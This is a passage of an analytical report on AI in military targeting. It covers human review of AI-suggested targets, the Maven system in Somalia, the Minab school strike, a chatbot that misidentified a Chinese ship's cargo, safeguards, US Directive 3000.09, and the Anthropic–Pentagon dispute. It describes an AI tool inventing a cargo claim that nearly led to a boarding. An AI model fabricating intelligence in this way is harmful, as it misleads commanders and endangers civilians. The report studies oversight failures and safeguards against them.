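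The disagreement matters because the two explanations need different remedies. If officers rushed, a minimum review time might have helped. If commanders had decided to accept a 70 per cent chance that a person was a militant, an officer could study every file for an hour, follow orders exactly and still be wrong about three in every ten people they approved. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that an army that orders its staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants can get bad results even if no individual shows automation bias. The records that would show which explanation better fits Lavender are secret.

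### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers who don't know how to build a target file themselves will also struggle to see what is missing from one. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people to do the work. AI did not cause this decline, but it gives armies a reason not to reverse it, because 20 people with good software can appear to replace the specialists who left.

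Some evidence from medicine suggests that using AI can erode skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22 per cent of examinations, down from 28 per cent before the AI was introduced. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. There seems to be no comparable measurement for military analysts.

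An army would find this kind of loss hard to notice, because the staff's results look as good as ever while the software is working. The weakness appears only when the software fails or somebody needs to overrule it.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia

If human review worked well, one might expect software that finds targets faster not to increase harm to civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, looks at Somalia, where American forces began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017. *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the Airwars counts for the two years on either side of that date.

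| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The number of deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average of about 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the rise in that average to 0.52. With so few strikes, the increase from one in seven to one in five could easily be chance.

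In 2017, the Trump administration also declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities and loosened a rule that had required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have led to more strikes and made each one riskier without any AI. The Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, and Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it almost impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven made strikes more accurate or reduced harm, is easier to defend.

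A 2019 strike in Syria shows what reviewers had to judge. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat later said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

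If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. People had to decide whether it was a threat, and image recognition could not show who was inside. Even detection was often unreliable in those years. Early Maven models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, though these figures are not specific to Somalia or Syria.

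Palantir said in response to the Airwars analysis that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Pentagon could test that claim by comparing strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules of engagement. Outsiders cannot make the comparison because they do not know which strikes used Maven.

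## Safeguards that would keep human judgement effective

An officer who first sees a proposed target minutes before a strike is the last of many people who could catch a mistake. Useful safeguards therefore start long before approval, and some apply only after the strike. Researchers have tested few of them in controlled experiments, so most of the evidence comes from accidents in which a safeguard was missing or failed.

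### Before use

Lawyers can review a new weapon before soldiers receive it, to check that it has some lawful use. This can keep out a weapon that cannot distinguish a barracks from a hospital in the places where the army expects to fight. A review costs little, but it depends on the description of the weapon that the lawyers are given. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, wants such descriptions to specify which functions of a system are autonomous, within what limits, and how units will apply those limits in practice. Lawyers may never review a chatbot if the army buys it as office software.

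Realistic testing can reveal when software that works in a demonstration fails in the field. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times. In fog, it was right less than 30 per cent of the time, so an officer who knew only the average would have trusted it far too much in those conditions. The software has probably improved since then.

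Good testing takes a long time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system errs less than 1 per cent of the time, testers need about 300 consecutive error-free independent trials (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For an error rate below 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000. The trials should include smoke, snow and camouflage, and testers may have to repeat them after a major update. Delay can also do harm. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, recalls that early laser-guided bombs were technically viable well before American forces used them widely, partly because of long testing cycles. The unguided bombs used in the meantime presumably killed some bystanders.

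Admiral Bradley said in May that Special Operations Command tests its AI tools before deploying them (White and Schogol, 2026, *AI in special operations will always have 'a human in the loop'*). The analyst who wrote the false report about the Chinese ship worked for the same command. Nobody has said whether the chatbot was among the tools tested, but testing the software alone would not have covered how an analyst used its answers.

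Limits on target type, area and duration reduce errors even if the software does not improve. Suppose a loitering munition is searching for missile launchers. Lorries that resemble launchers appear at a rate of 0.05 per square kilometre per hour, and the software mistakes one in 20 of them for a launcher.

- Searching 100 km² for 2 hours: 100 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5 expected mistakes
- Searching 1 km² for 10 minutes: 1 × ⅙ × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0004 expected mistakes

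The tighter limits make mistakes 1,200 times rarer, but they also make the munition much less likely to find a launcher. They therefore suit an army that already knows roughly where to look. The best evidence for limiting target types is the case of the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. Narrower criteria in the battery's computer could have excluded the descending jet.

### When information arrives

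A label on a report can show where each claim came from, how old it is and what AI did to it. In the case of the Chinese ship, a label could have shown commanders that a chatbot had identified the cargo, which they apparently did not know. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the Pentagon's principles already require military AI to be traceable.

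Labels also have to stay with information when it is copied. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a congressional committee in May that AI "bots" had converted top secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds during the Iran war, so that troops could share it with drone operators. Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) describes this as useful office work, which it probably was. But lowering a document's classification often means removing details of its sources, which a sceptical reader needs.

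Labels are quick to write but can easily become useless. If AI has been used on every document, readers can't tell from "AI-assisted" whether it corrected a spelling or invented a cargo. A specific label such as "AI inferred the cargo; no document names it" would be much more helpful. People also ignore labels, as commanders reportedly did with the warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. A stronger safeguard would keep an old record off a target list until a named officer had rechecked it or signed for using it unchecked.

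Stating how uncertain an assessment is helps keep a guess from being treated as fact as it moves up the chain of command. If a report says "probably enrichment equipment, based on one vague manifest entry", the commander can check that entry. A percentage is useful only if somebody has compared earlier percentages with what turned out to be true. About 80 of every 100 claims rated 80 per cent likely should be correct. Making this comparison takes staff time long after the commander has lost interest in the original question.

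Checking information against a second, independent source has the best record of any safeguard here, because it ended the American nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980. It is also part of ordinary targeting, in which staff corroborate the intelligence and examine the target and any nearby civilians as close to real time as possible, according to a description quoted in The Intercept (2026). Just Security reports that before the Minab strike, officers built the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data without checking them against current imagery, although the building had strong visual signs of being a school.

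Such a check would take little staff time relative to the scale of a fast campaign. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn declaration that AI had helped the military deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. If an analyst spent 15 minutes comparing each target with a recent picture, the work would take 500 hours, or about 16 people on eight-hour shifts for four days. Recent pictures may be scarcer than analysts, but the wall around the school was about ten years old, so even a picture from the previous summer would have shown it.

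### At the decision

A minimum review time is meant to prevent approvals like the 20-second ones that an Israeli officer described in the Lavender case. Slowing people down has some experimental support. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard found that people followed an AI's wrong advice less often when the program made them wait for the advice, ask for it or give their own answer first. Participants disliked these versions. Their task, choosing ingredients for healthier meals, was also very different from approving air strikes. A reviewer with nothing new to look at can wait for the timer to run out, so the review period should include a task, such as opening the latest image.

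Armies could test whether reviewers are really checking targets by planting errors in the files they review. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of harmless bags. A targeting staff could receive 20 files a week that wrongly describe a school or a clinic as a military site. If reviewers approved 15 of them, their commander would learn that the checks were failing before a real mistake killed anyone. These tests would create extra work and a new hazard, because someone would have to make certain that a planted target could never reach a weapon.

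Authority to refuse addresses a different failure, in which a junior officer has doubts but says nothing, or speaks and is ignored. The Navy blamed a lack of "forceful backup" for the *Gettysburg* shootdown, and when an officer on the *Vincennes* suggested that the aircraft was commercial, the only reply was a raised hand. Officers will use this authority only if refusing is routine. Reviewers who refuse more often will also reject some legitimate targets, and if the army punishes them every time they do, they will soon approve everything.

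Assigning someone to object makes dissent part of their job. The American military's civilian-harm teams included people with roughly this role, but the Pentagon had cut those teams by about 90 per cent, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it checked the Minab site before the strike. The full team might have missed the school too, but cutting it saved only nine posts in a command that was preparing thousands of strikes.

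An appointed objector can become a formality. Israeli military intelligence has had a devil's-advocate unit since it failed to foresee the 1973 war, but Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023. Objectors are more likely to be useful if they can delay an operation until someone answers their question.

### While the operation is under way

The power to abort helps when correct information arrives late. It worked in the ship case, and the *Gettysburg* never fired on the third jet it had targeted. It apparently could not have helped in Minab, because nobody who could have stopped the missiles knew anything was wrong. An enemy can also jam an abort channel or use it to send false orders to stop, so engineers have to protect it with encryption and a backup.

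A weapon needs a default action in case its link fails, and the safe choice depends on the weapon. A surveillance drone can fly home. An air-defence battery that holds fire whenever it loses contact may leave a town undefended. An attack drone that turns back whenever its link drops can be defeated by jamming, which is why terminal guidance lets a drone complete its attack without the link.

One compromise is to let a drone that loses its link to the operator finish its attack only if it is seconds from the target, and otherwise make it disarm itself. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone 300 metres away arrives in about 11 seconds, while one three kilometres away needs almost two minutes, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target. The army would lose some drones and some targets under this rule, and the drone could still hit an ambulance that arrived in the last 11 seconds.

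### Afterwards

Logs help investigators find out what went wrong. Without the *Vincennes* tapes, they would have had to rely much more on the crew's mistaken memories. For a decision-support system, a useful log would include the user's question, the data and software version used to answer it, who saw the answer and how long they spent on it. Storage is cheap. The bigger drawback is that a captured or leaked log could reveal how an army chooses targets.

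Logs are of little use if nobody investigates or if the findings stay secret. The inquiry into the Minab strike began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and its findings are still unpublished. Egypt Independent reports that, according to one of CNN's sources, the military used classification powers normally reserved for highly sensitive matters to restrict even basic information about the war. In October, David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, could say only that he *believed* a human had made the final decision to strike (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)).

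*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues that grave civilian harm should trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account. A pause would prevent the same fault from causing more deaths while investigators look for it, but a complete pause could seriously disrupt military operations, because Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. A narrower pause might cover only targets whose records came from the same database as the school's record and had gone unchecked for as long.

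Naming the people responsible gives them a reason to care about these safeguards. When Rangers under Ramos's command fired at the wrong place in 2009, he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own, which a program cannot do. But naming only the person who gave final approval can make that person a scapegoat for bad data or faulty equipment. In the case of the Minab school, an army would also need to name whoever was responsible for the database entry and whoever decided that old records were good enough.

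### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command did not wait for a published inquiry. Together with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, it made dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report from September:

- Maven now re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags anomalies and contradictions.
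- It helps analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use.
- Analysts receive more open-source information about civilian activity near a target.
- Staff follow stricter procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

Officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. It also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so when it flags a bad entry, a person has to fix it or the error will remain for the next user.

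The changes are well suited to the failure, but there is no public data on how many errors the new system has caught or missed. Some defence officials and outside experts still expect outdated intelligence to cause deadly mistakes.

Open sources can also mislead, because an enemy can create a website for a fake school and claim that a headquarters building is that school. But missing one target because of a fake school is a less serious error than killing children by striking a real school that was dismissed as fake.

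### Can one AI check another?

Before the strike, some Central Command staff already expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence, according to the Bloomberg investigation that described the cuts to the civilian-harm team. Palantir says it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it. The staff and the company each seem to have thought checking was someone else's job. Now that checking is officially one of Maven's functions, staff may rely on the system even more.

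How well an AI check works depends more on the data it receives than on how capable it is. Suppose 100 proposed targets are wrong, 60 because the database is out of date and 40 because somebody misread a correct record. An AI checker that uses only the same database might catch 36 of the 40 misreadings, but it cannot catch the other 60 errors. A perfect checker with the same data would catch only four more. If the first checker also receives recent satellite pictures, and detects the changes at 80 per cent of the outdated sites, it catches another 48 errors, for a total of 84.

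Semafor describes the failure to notice gradual changes in the satellite pictures as a mistake AI would be unlikely to make. That seems plausible, since software can consistently compare thousands of old and new images. Ramos, who opposes letting machines make lethal decisions, also thinks a system that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped him in 2009. In both cases the AI gives a person a reason to look again, and a false alarm usually wastes only the time spent checking.

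Two programs that share data can agree because they rely on the same error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing intelligence failures and build them into the targeting process. If one program selects a target from an outdated database entry and a second confirms that the target matches that entry, the reviewer sees two approvals based on the same record.

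The Pentagon is also reducing the number of separate systems. Its AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis tools (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). A shared system could have helped in Minab, where an analyst's warning never reached the target database. But a fault in Maven could now affect checks that used to be separate. The sensible arrangement is to share warnings widely while keeping at least one check whose evidence doesn't come from Maven, such as an analyst who looks at the picture before seeing Maven's answer.

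### The Chinese ship as a worked example

The safeguards would have applied at different points in the sequence of events that led from a cargo manifest to aircraft in the air. Because the documents are secret, the effects described below are partly guesses.

| Link | Safeguard | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Label giving the source and its reliability | Shows that a manifest is only the shipper's word, but does not stop the error |
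| Chatbot's answer | Testing on similar cargo questions, and a rule that every claim must cite a passage | The analyst looks for the passage about nuclear components and probably finds none |
| Formatted report | Label for AI involvement, with the confidence level written by the analyst | Readers learn that a chatbot identified the cargo and ask for the evidence |
| Circulation | Second independent source | Another office reads the manifest and intercepts without seeing the chatbot's answer |
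| Order to prepare | A person assigned to object, with authority to delay the boarding | Somebody checks the source while the boarding party gets ready |
| Boarding | Power to abort | Stops the operation, as actually happened |
| Afterwards | Log and investigation | Shows which tool failed and how officials caught the error |

The rule about citing passages looks the most worthwhile for the effort, because it would have stopped the error before anyone else saw it and would have taken the analyst a few minutes. It would not work if the chatbot cited a real passage but summarized it wrongly, so the second office should check the documents themselves. A minimum review time for the commanders would have achieved little by itself, because they had only the finished report to review.

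### When there is no time to check

Many officers accept these safeguards when the target is a ship or a building, but not when it is an incoming missile. A ship's radar may not detect a missile skimming the waves until it is about 25 kilometres away. At 900 metres a second, the missile arrives in under 30 seconds. The interceptor needs part of that time to reach it, so waiting for a person to approve each shot could mean losing the ship. Military leaders working on Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, see a key role for AI in speeding up decisions, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

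Speed can matter in attack as well. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, has said that AI lets his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. A newer tool is supposed to give commanders new target options as quickly (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). General Joseph Votel, who held Cooper's post from 2016 to 2019, supports using AI in target selection because his analysts often had to leave information unread. His argument is about accuracy as much as speed, since the unread information might have included a reason not to strike.

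An army that pauses for human judgement cannot count on an enemy with automatic weapons to pause too. Ross Coffman, a retired general who helped run the Army's modernisation command, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are trying to replace humans with AI, and gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when it detects movement. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports similar concern about fast, reckless enemy AI agents with less oversight. Coffman offered no evidence about how far these countries have got, and a weapon that fires at any movement has the drawback that it will also shoot its owner's soldiers.

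The cautious commanders do not reject military AI outright. Bradley insists that there will "always be a human in the loop" when special forces use violence, but he can also imagine AI determining which targets to hit, provided people are confident that it will strike only where they intend. He compared this to throwing a stone from a sling and having to trust that it will hit its target. David Deptula, the main planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, accepts AI that supports a strike decision but not AI that controls it.

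Bradley's sling suggests a good reply to the objection about speed. Nobody can call back a stone, so the thrower exercises judgement beforehand. A commander can likewise authorise a ship's defences to fire automatically for the next hour, in one sector, at objects moving faster than any airliner. A person has then made the important decision with time to think, and the machine applies it in seconds. (A stone cannot choose a different target on the way, however, so software needs tighter limits than a sling does.)

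Limits set in advance can still fail. A limit on target speed would not have stopped the Patriot launch that killed an American pilot in 2003, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile. Preventing that accident would have required a limit on what the interceptor could hit after launch, or an order keeping friendly aircraft out of the area.

Oversight can also vary with the stakes. Automatic fire is easiest to justify against a missile over empty sea, where waiting may kill a crew and a mistake may waste only an interceptor. It is much harder to justify against a building, which will still be there tomorrow. The argument that there are only seconds to act does not apply to the Minab school or the Chinese ship. Defense One (2026) concluded in March that Maven had let targeting in Iran move faster than people could validate it, but the enemy had not forced anyone to move at that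 pace against a fixed target that had been on file for years.

A commander in a hurry can call any target urgent to get a faster review. An army could reduce this temptation by deciding in peacetime which targets qualify, such as a launcher preparing to fire, and by logging the name of anyone who uses the faster review for other targets. Commanders would lose some freedom to improvise, and a few genuine emergencies would not fit the list.

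## National rules and the conditions set by AI suppliers

Most safeguards last only if an order, a law or a contract requires them. Armies usually write their own rules on AI, under laws that parliaments pass. In 2026 an American AI company also insisted that its contract with the Pentagon limit how its AI could be used, and the US government responded by excluding the company from government work.

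### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known national rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. (The Trump administration also calls the department the Department of War.) The current version requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

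The directive does not define "appropriate". It bans no type of weapon, and it does not require a person to approve each shot. What it does set out is a procedure:

1. Officials decide whether a weapon is autonomous. One that selects its own targets still counts if an operator can override it.
2. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The head of research signs the first time and the head of acquisition the second.
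3. These officials check that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that it will break off or ask an operator if it cannot. They also check that trained operators can understand it and switch its functions off, and that lawyers have reviewed it.
4. The armed services test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They test again after changes to the software, and a substantially different algorithm or set of targets needs new approval.

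The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review, though not from testing. The first is semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. The second is supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks. The third is similar systems that defend drones. The fourth is non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, used against equipment.

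Each exemption is reasonable, but together they cover a lot. Patriot and Aegis defend people against attacks that leave little time, and the Tomahawk that hit the school in Minab flew to a target that people had chosen. None of the American misfires described earlier involved a weapon that would clearly need senior approval under today's rules. It is also hard to tell how often any weapon needs that approval. As of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through the review, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the process for any particular weapon.

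### What it leaves out

The directive excludes cyber tools, mines and any system that is not a weapon system. Software that is built into a weapon and suggests targets to its operator counts as semi-autonomous. But when Maven suggests a target to an officer, who then orders a strike with a separate missile, the software seems to fall outside the directive. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo also seems to fall outside it.

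CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but if every substantial change to Maven had needed three senior signatures, the changes Central Command made after Minab might have taken much longer. Requiring the directive's tests for such software, but not the signatures, would provide much of the benefit.

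The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommended tightening the definitions without a wholesale rewrite. There is no public sign that the Pentagon had issued a new version by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. Congressional committees may know more, because a law passed in December 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell them of any change within 30 days.

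Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), indicates little about what the new text will contain. It requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is a form of oversight, but it does not require people to make the decision themselves. The order mentions human oversight only once, when it criticizes America's competitors for neglecting it.

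A rushed revision could itself lead to a crisis. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident, hoping that an angry ally would then withdraw American basing or overflight rights.

### Faster adoption and fewer checkers

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told staff that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". The department wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

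Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, and it gives the deputy secretary the decision to waive the senior review. The strategy does not mention the directive, so it is unclear whether the board could waive that review. The 30-day target affects decision support more directly, because it leaves little time to test each new model.

The department has fewer people to do the checking. It has already cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent. Its latest budget request would cut the operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive relies on that office to judge whether a weapon's tests were realistic.

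The same article describes the most important bill on the subject, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence act, which the committee finished on 10 June. It would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law, and would require that:

- operators can supervise a system, intervene and end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control
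- the system keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets
- the Pentagon collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository.

The draft also bars AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It does not oppose autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But it would partly define "appropriate" for the first time, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. The repository may be the most useful part, because Kabba complained to the Security Council about the lack of data on military AI, and near misses such as the abandoned plan to board the Chinese ship now become known only if somebody talks to a reporter.

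Both chambers have to agree on a final text. The laws Congress has already passed on non-nuclear weapons are more limited and mainly require reports. An act of December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

The draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Defence Secretary Hegseth did not wait for it and on 30 September announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command in initial operation by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, dated 30 November,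 Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress passes no legislation.

One headquarters could train operators to a common standard and spot a fault that appears in several services. But its approved mission is about building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means spending less on weapons than the enemy loses to them. The Pentagon will see careful testing as delay if it judges the command by the number of drones delivered.

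### What other governments promise

Suppose a soldier releases a loitering munition that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes and attacks the first missile launcher it recognises, without anyone approving the attack. The American directive would permit this weapon after a senior review. Five other governments describe human control in quite different terms, but their wording also seems to permit it.

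Britain's phrase comes from a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy. The Dutch phrase comes from a 2017 paper for UN talks on weapons, and the Chinese, Russian and Israeli phrases come from papers or statements for the same talks.

| Country | Operative phrase | What it would permit |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "context-appropriate human involvement" | The munition, because the ministry accepts limits set before launch as a form of control |
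| China (2018) | "impossibility for termination", one of five features of the weapons it would ban | The munition, if it has a working off switch, and possibly even if it does not |
| Russia (early 2020s) | intervention by an operator or an "upper-level control system" | The munition, even if the system supervising it is another machine |
| Israel (2018) | "safe to assume that human judgment will be an integral part" | The munition, because people designed it, tested it and chose to use it |
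| Netherlands | meaningful human control in "the wider loop" | The munition, if a person who understood what it would attack decided where and when to release it |

The ban China supports would cover only weapons that no army would want, although it makes China's position sound the strictest. To be banned, a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without any human control throughout its mission, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Israel's wording is a prediction that people will exercise judgement, and it does not oblige anyone to do so.

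The Dutch and British phrases require more, because somebody must set suitable limits in advance. This can be real control if the area is small and the commander knows what is in it, but neither phrase specifies how small the area must be or how much the commander must know.

The countries differ more in what they do inside their own armed forces. The United States publishes its review procedure, so outsiders can ask whether the Pentagon followed it, though the Pentagon may decline to answer. Britain issued a directive in 2024 that covers AI across its armed forces, including decision support, the largest gap in the American rules. China and Russia have published nothing as detailed.

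### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. American commands later used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

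The January strategy made a clash likely. It called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions, and its chief executive explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

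Amodei's argument about weapons was mainly technical. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's best models are not reliable enough to run them. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, but the department had not accepted. His argument about surveillance was political. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought the law had not caught up with what AI can do.

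Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or to use autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as quoted by Common Dreams. The department asked only to use the model for all lawful purposes. On this view, the law already sets the limits on use, and a supplier should not add its own. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon's proposed compromise came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

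Fortune suggests that the two sides may have meant different things by "autonomous". The loitering munition, for example, is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. It probably also fits Anthropic's definition of fully autonomous weapons, which are those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. But a soldier decided to release it, so it arguably does not operate "without human involvement", as Parnell put it. The Pentagon could have kept his promise and still used Claude in a weapon that Anthropic meant to exclude.

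On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei had written the day before that the label was reserved for American adversaries and that no American company had ever received it. He said officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the two exceptions, and that it made no sense to call Claude both a security risk and essential. The administration allowed six months to replace Claude, and within hours of the order American forces used Claude in an attack on Iran.

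Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. The company read it as restricting the use of Claude only as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, leaving contractors free to use it for other work (Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*). Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the two designations unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That case concerned an exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security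 risk in building Claude further into its systems. The court ruled on the department's legal powers and did not settle whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

Anthropic said it was considering further review. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. As of early December 2026, one designation stood, a judge had found the other unlawful, and no later ruling was publicly known.

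### What other suppliers accepted

The Pentagon quickly found alternatives, reaching agreements with OpenAI and xAI for classified work as the dispute grew. In early May it announced deals with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Oracle, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026)).

Most of the terms are secret, but OpenAI published part of its agreement in late February. The agreement allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out using the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, this excludes much less than Anthropic's wording did. OpenAI said that the agreement referred to the rules as they stood at signing. If that reading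 holds, the contract could preserve the 2023 standard even if the Pentagon later loosened its directive.

Trump's June memorandum further reduced suppliers' influence. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that a company could no longer withdraw a model on its own, even over safety concerns. But the rule also helps oversight, because if a supplier could change a model without telling anyone, the army's test results would no longer describe the system its officers were using.

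### Should a supplier set the limits?

The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know their product. A helicopter manufacturer states a maximum load, so an army that exceeds it has been warned. Anthropic's statement about reliability was a similar warning. A company is also normally free to decide what it sells, and a customer that dislikes the terms can buy from another supplier.

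One objection is that Anthropic is not accountable to voters, who can remove a government that uses weapons badly but not a company's board. Amodei accepted part of this point, writing that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Commanders also need to know that their tools will work during a war. If suppliers set different limits, an officer using three models may have to follow three sets of rules.

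Suppliers' limits are also easy to get around when there are many suppliers. Suppose eight companies could each provide a suitable model, and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing a certain use, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57. A refusal will rarely prevent a use of AI, though it can delay that use or make it a public issue.

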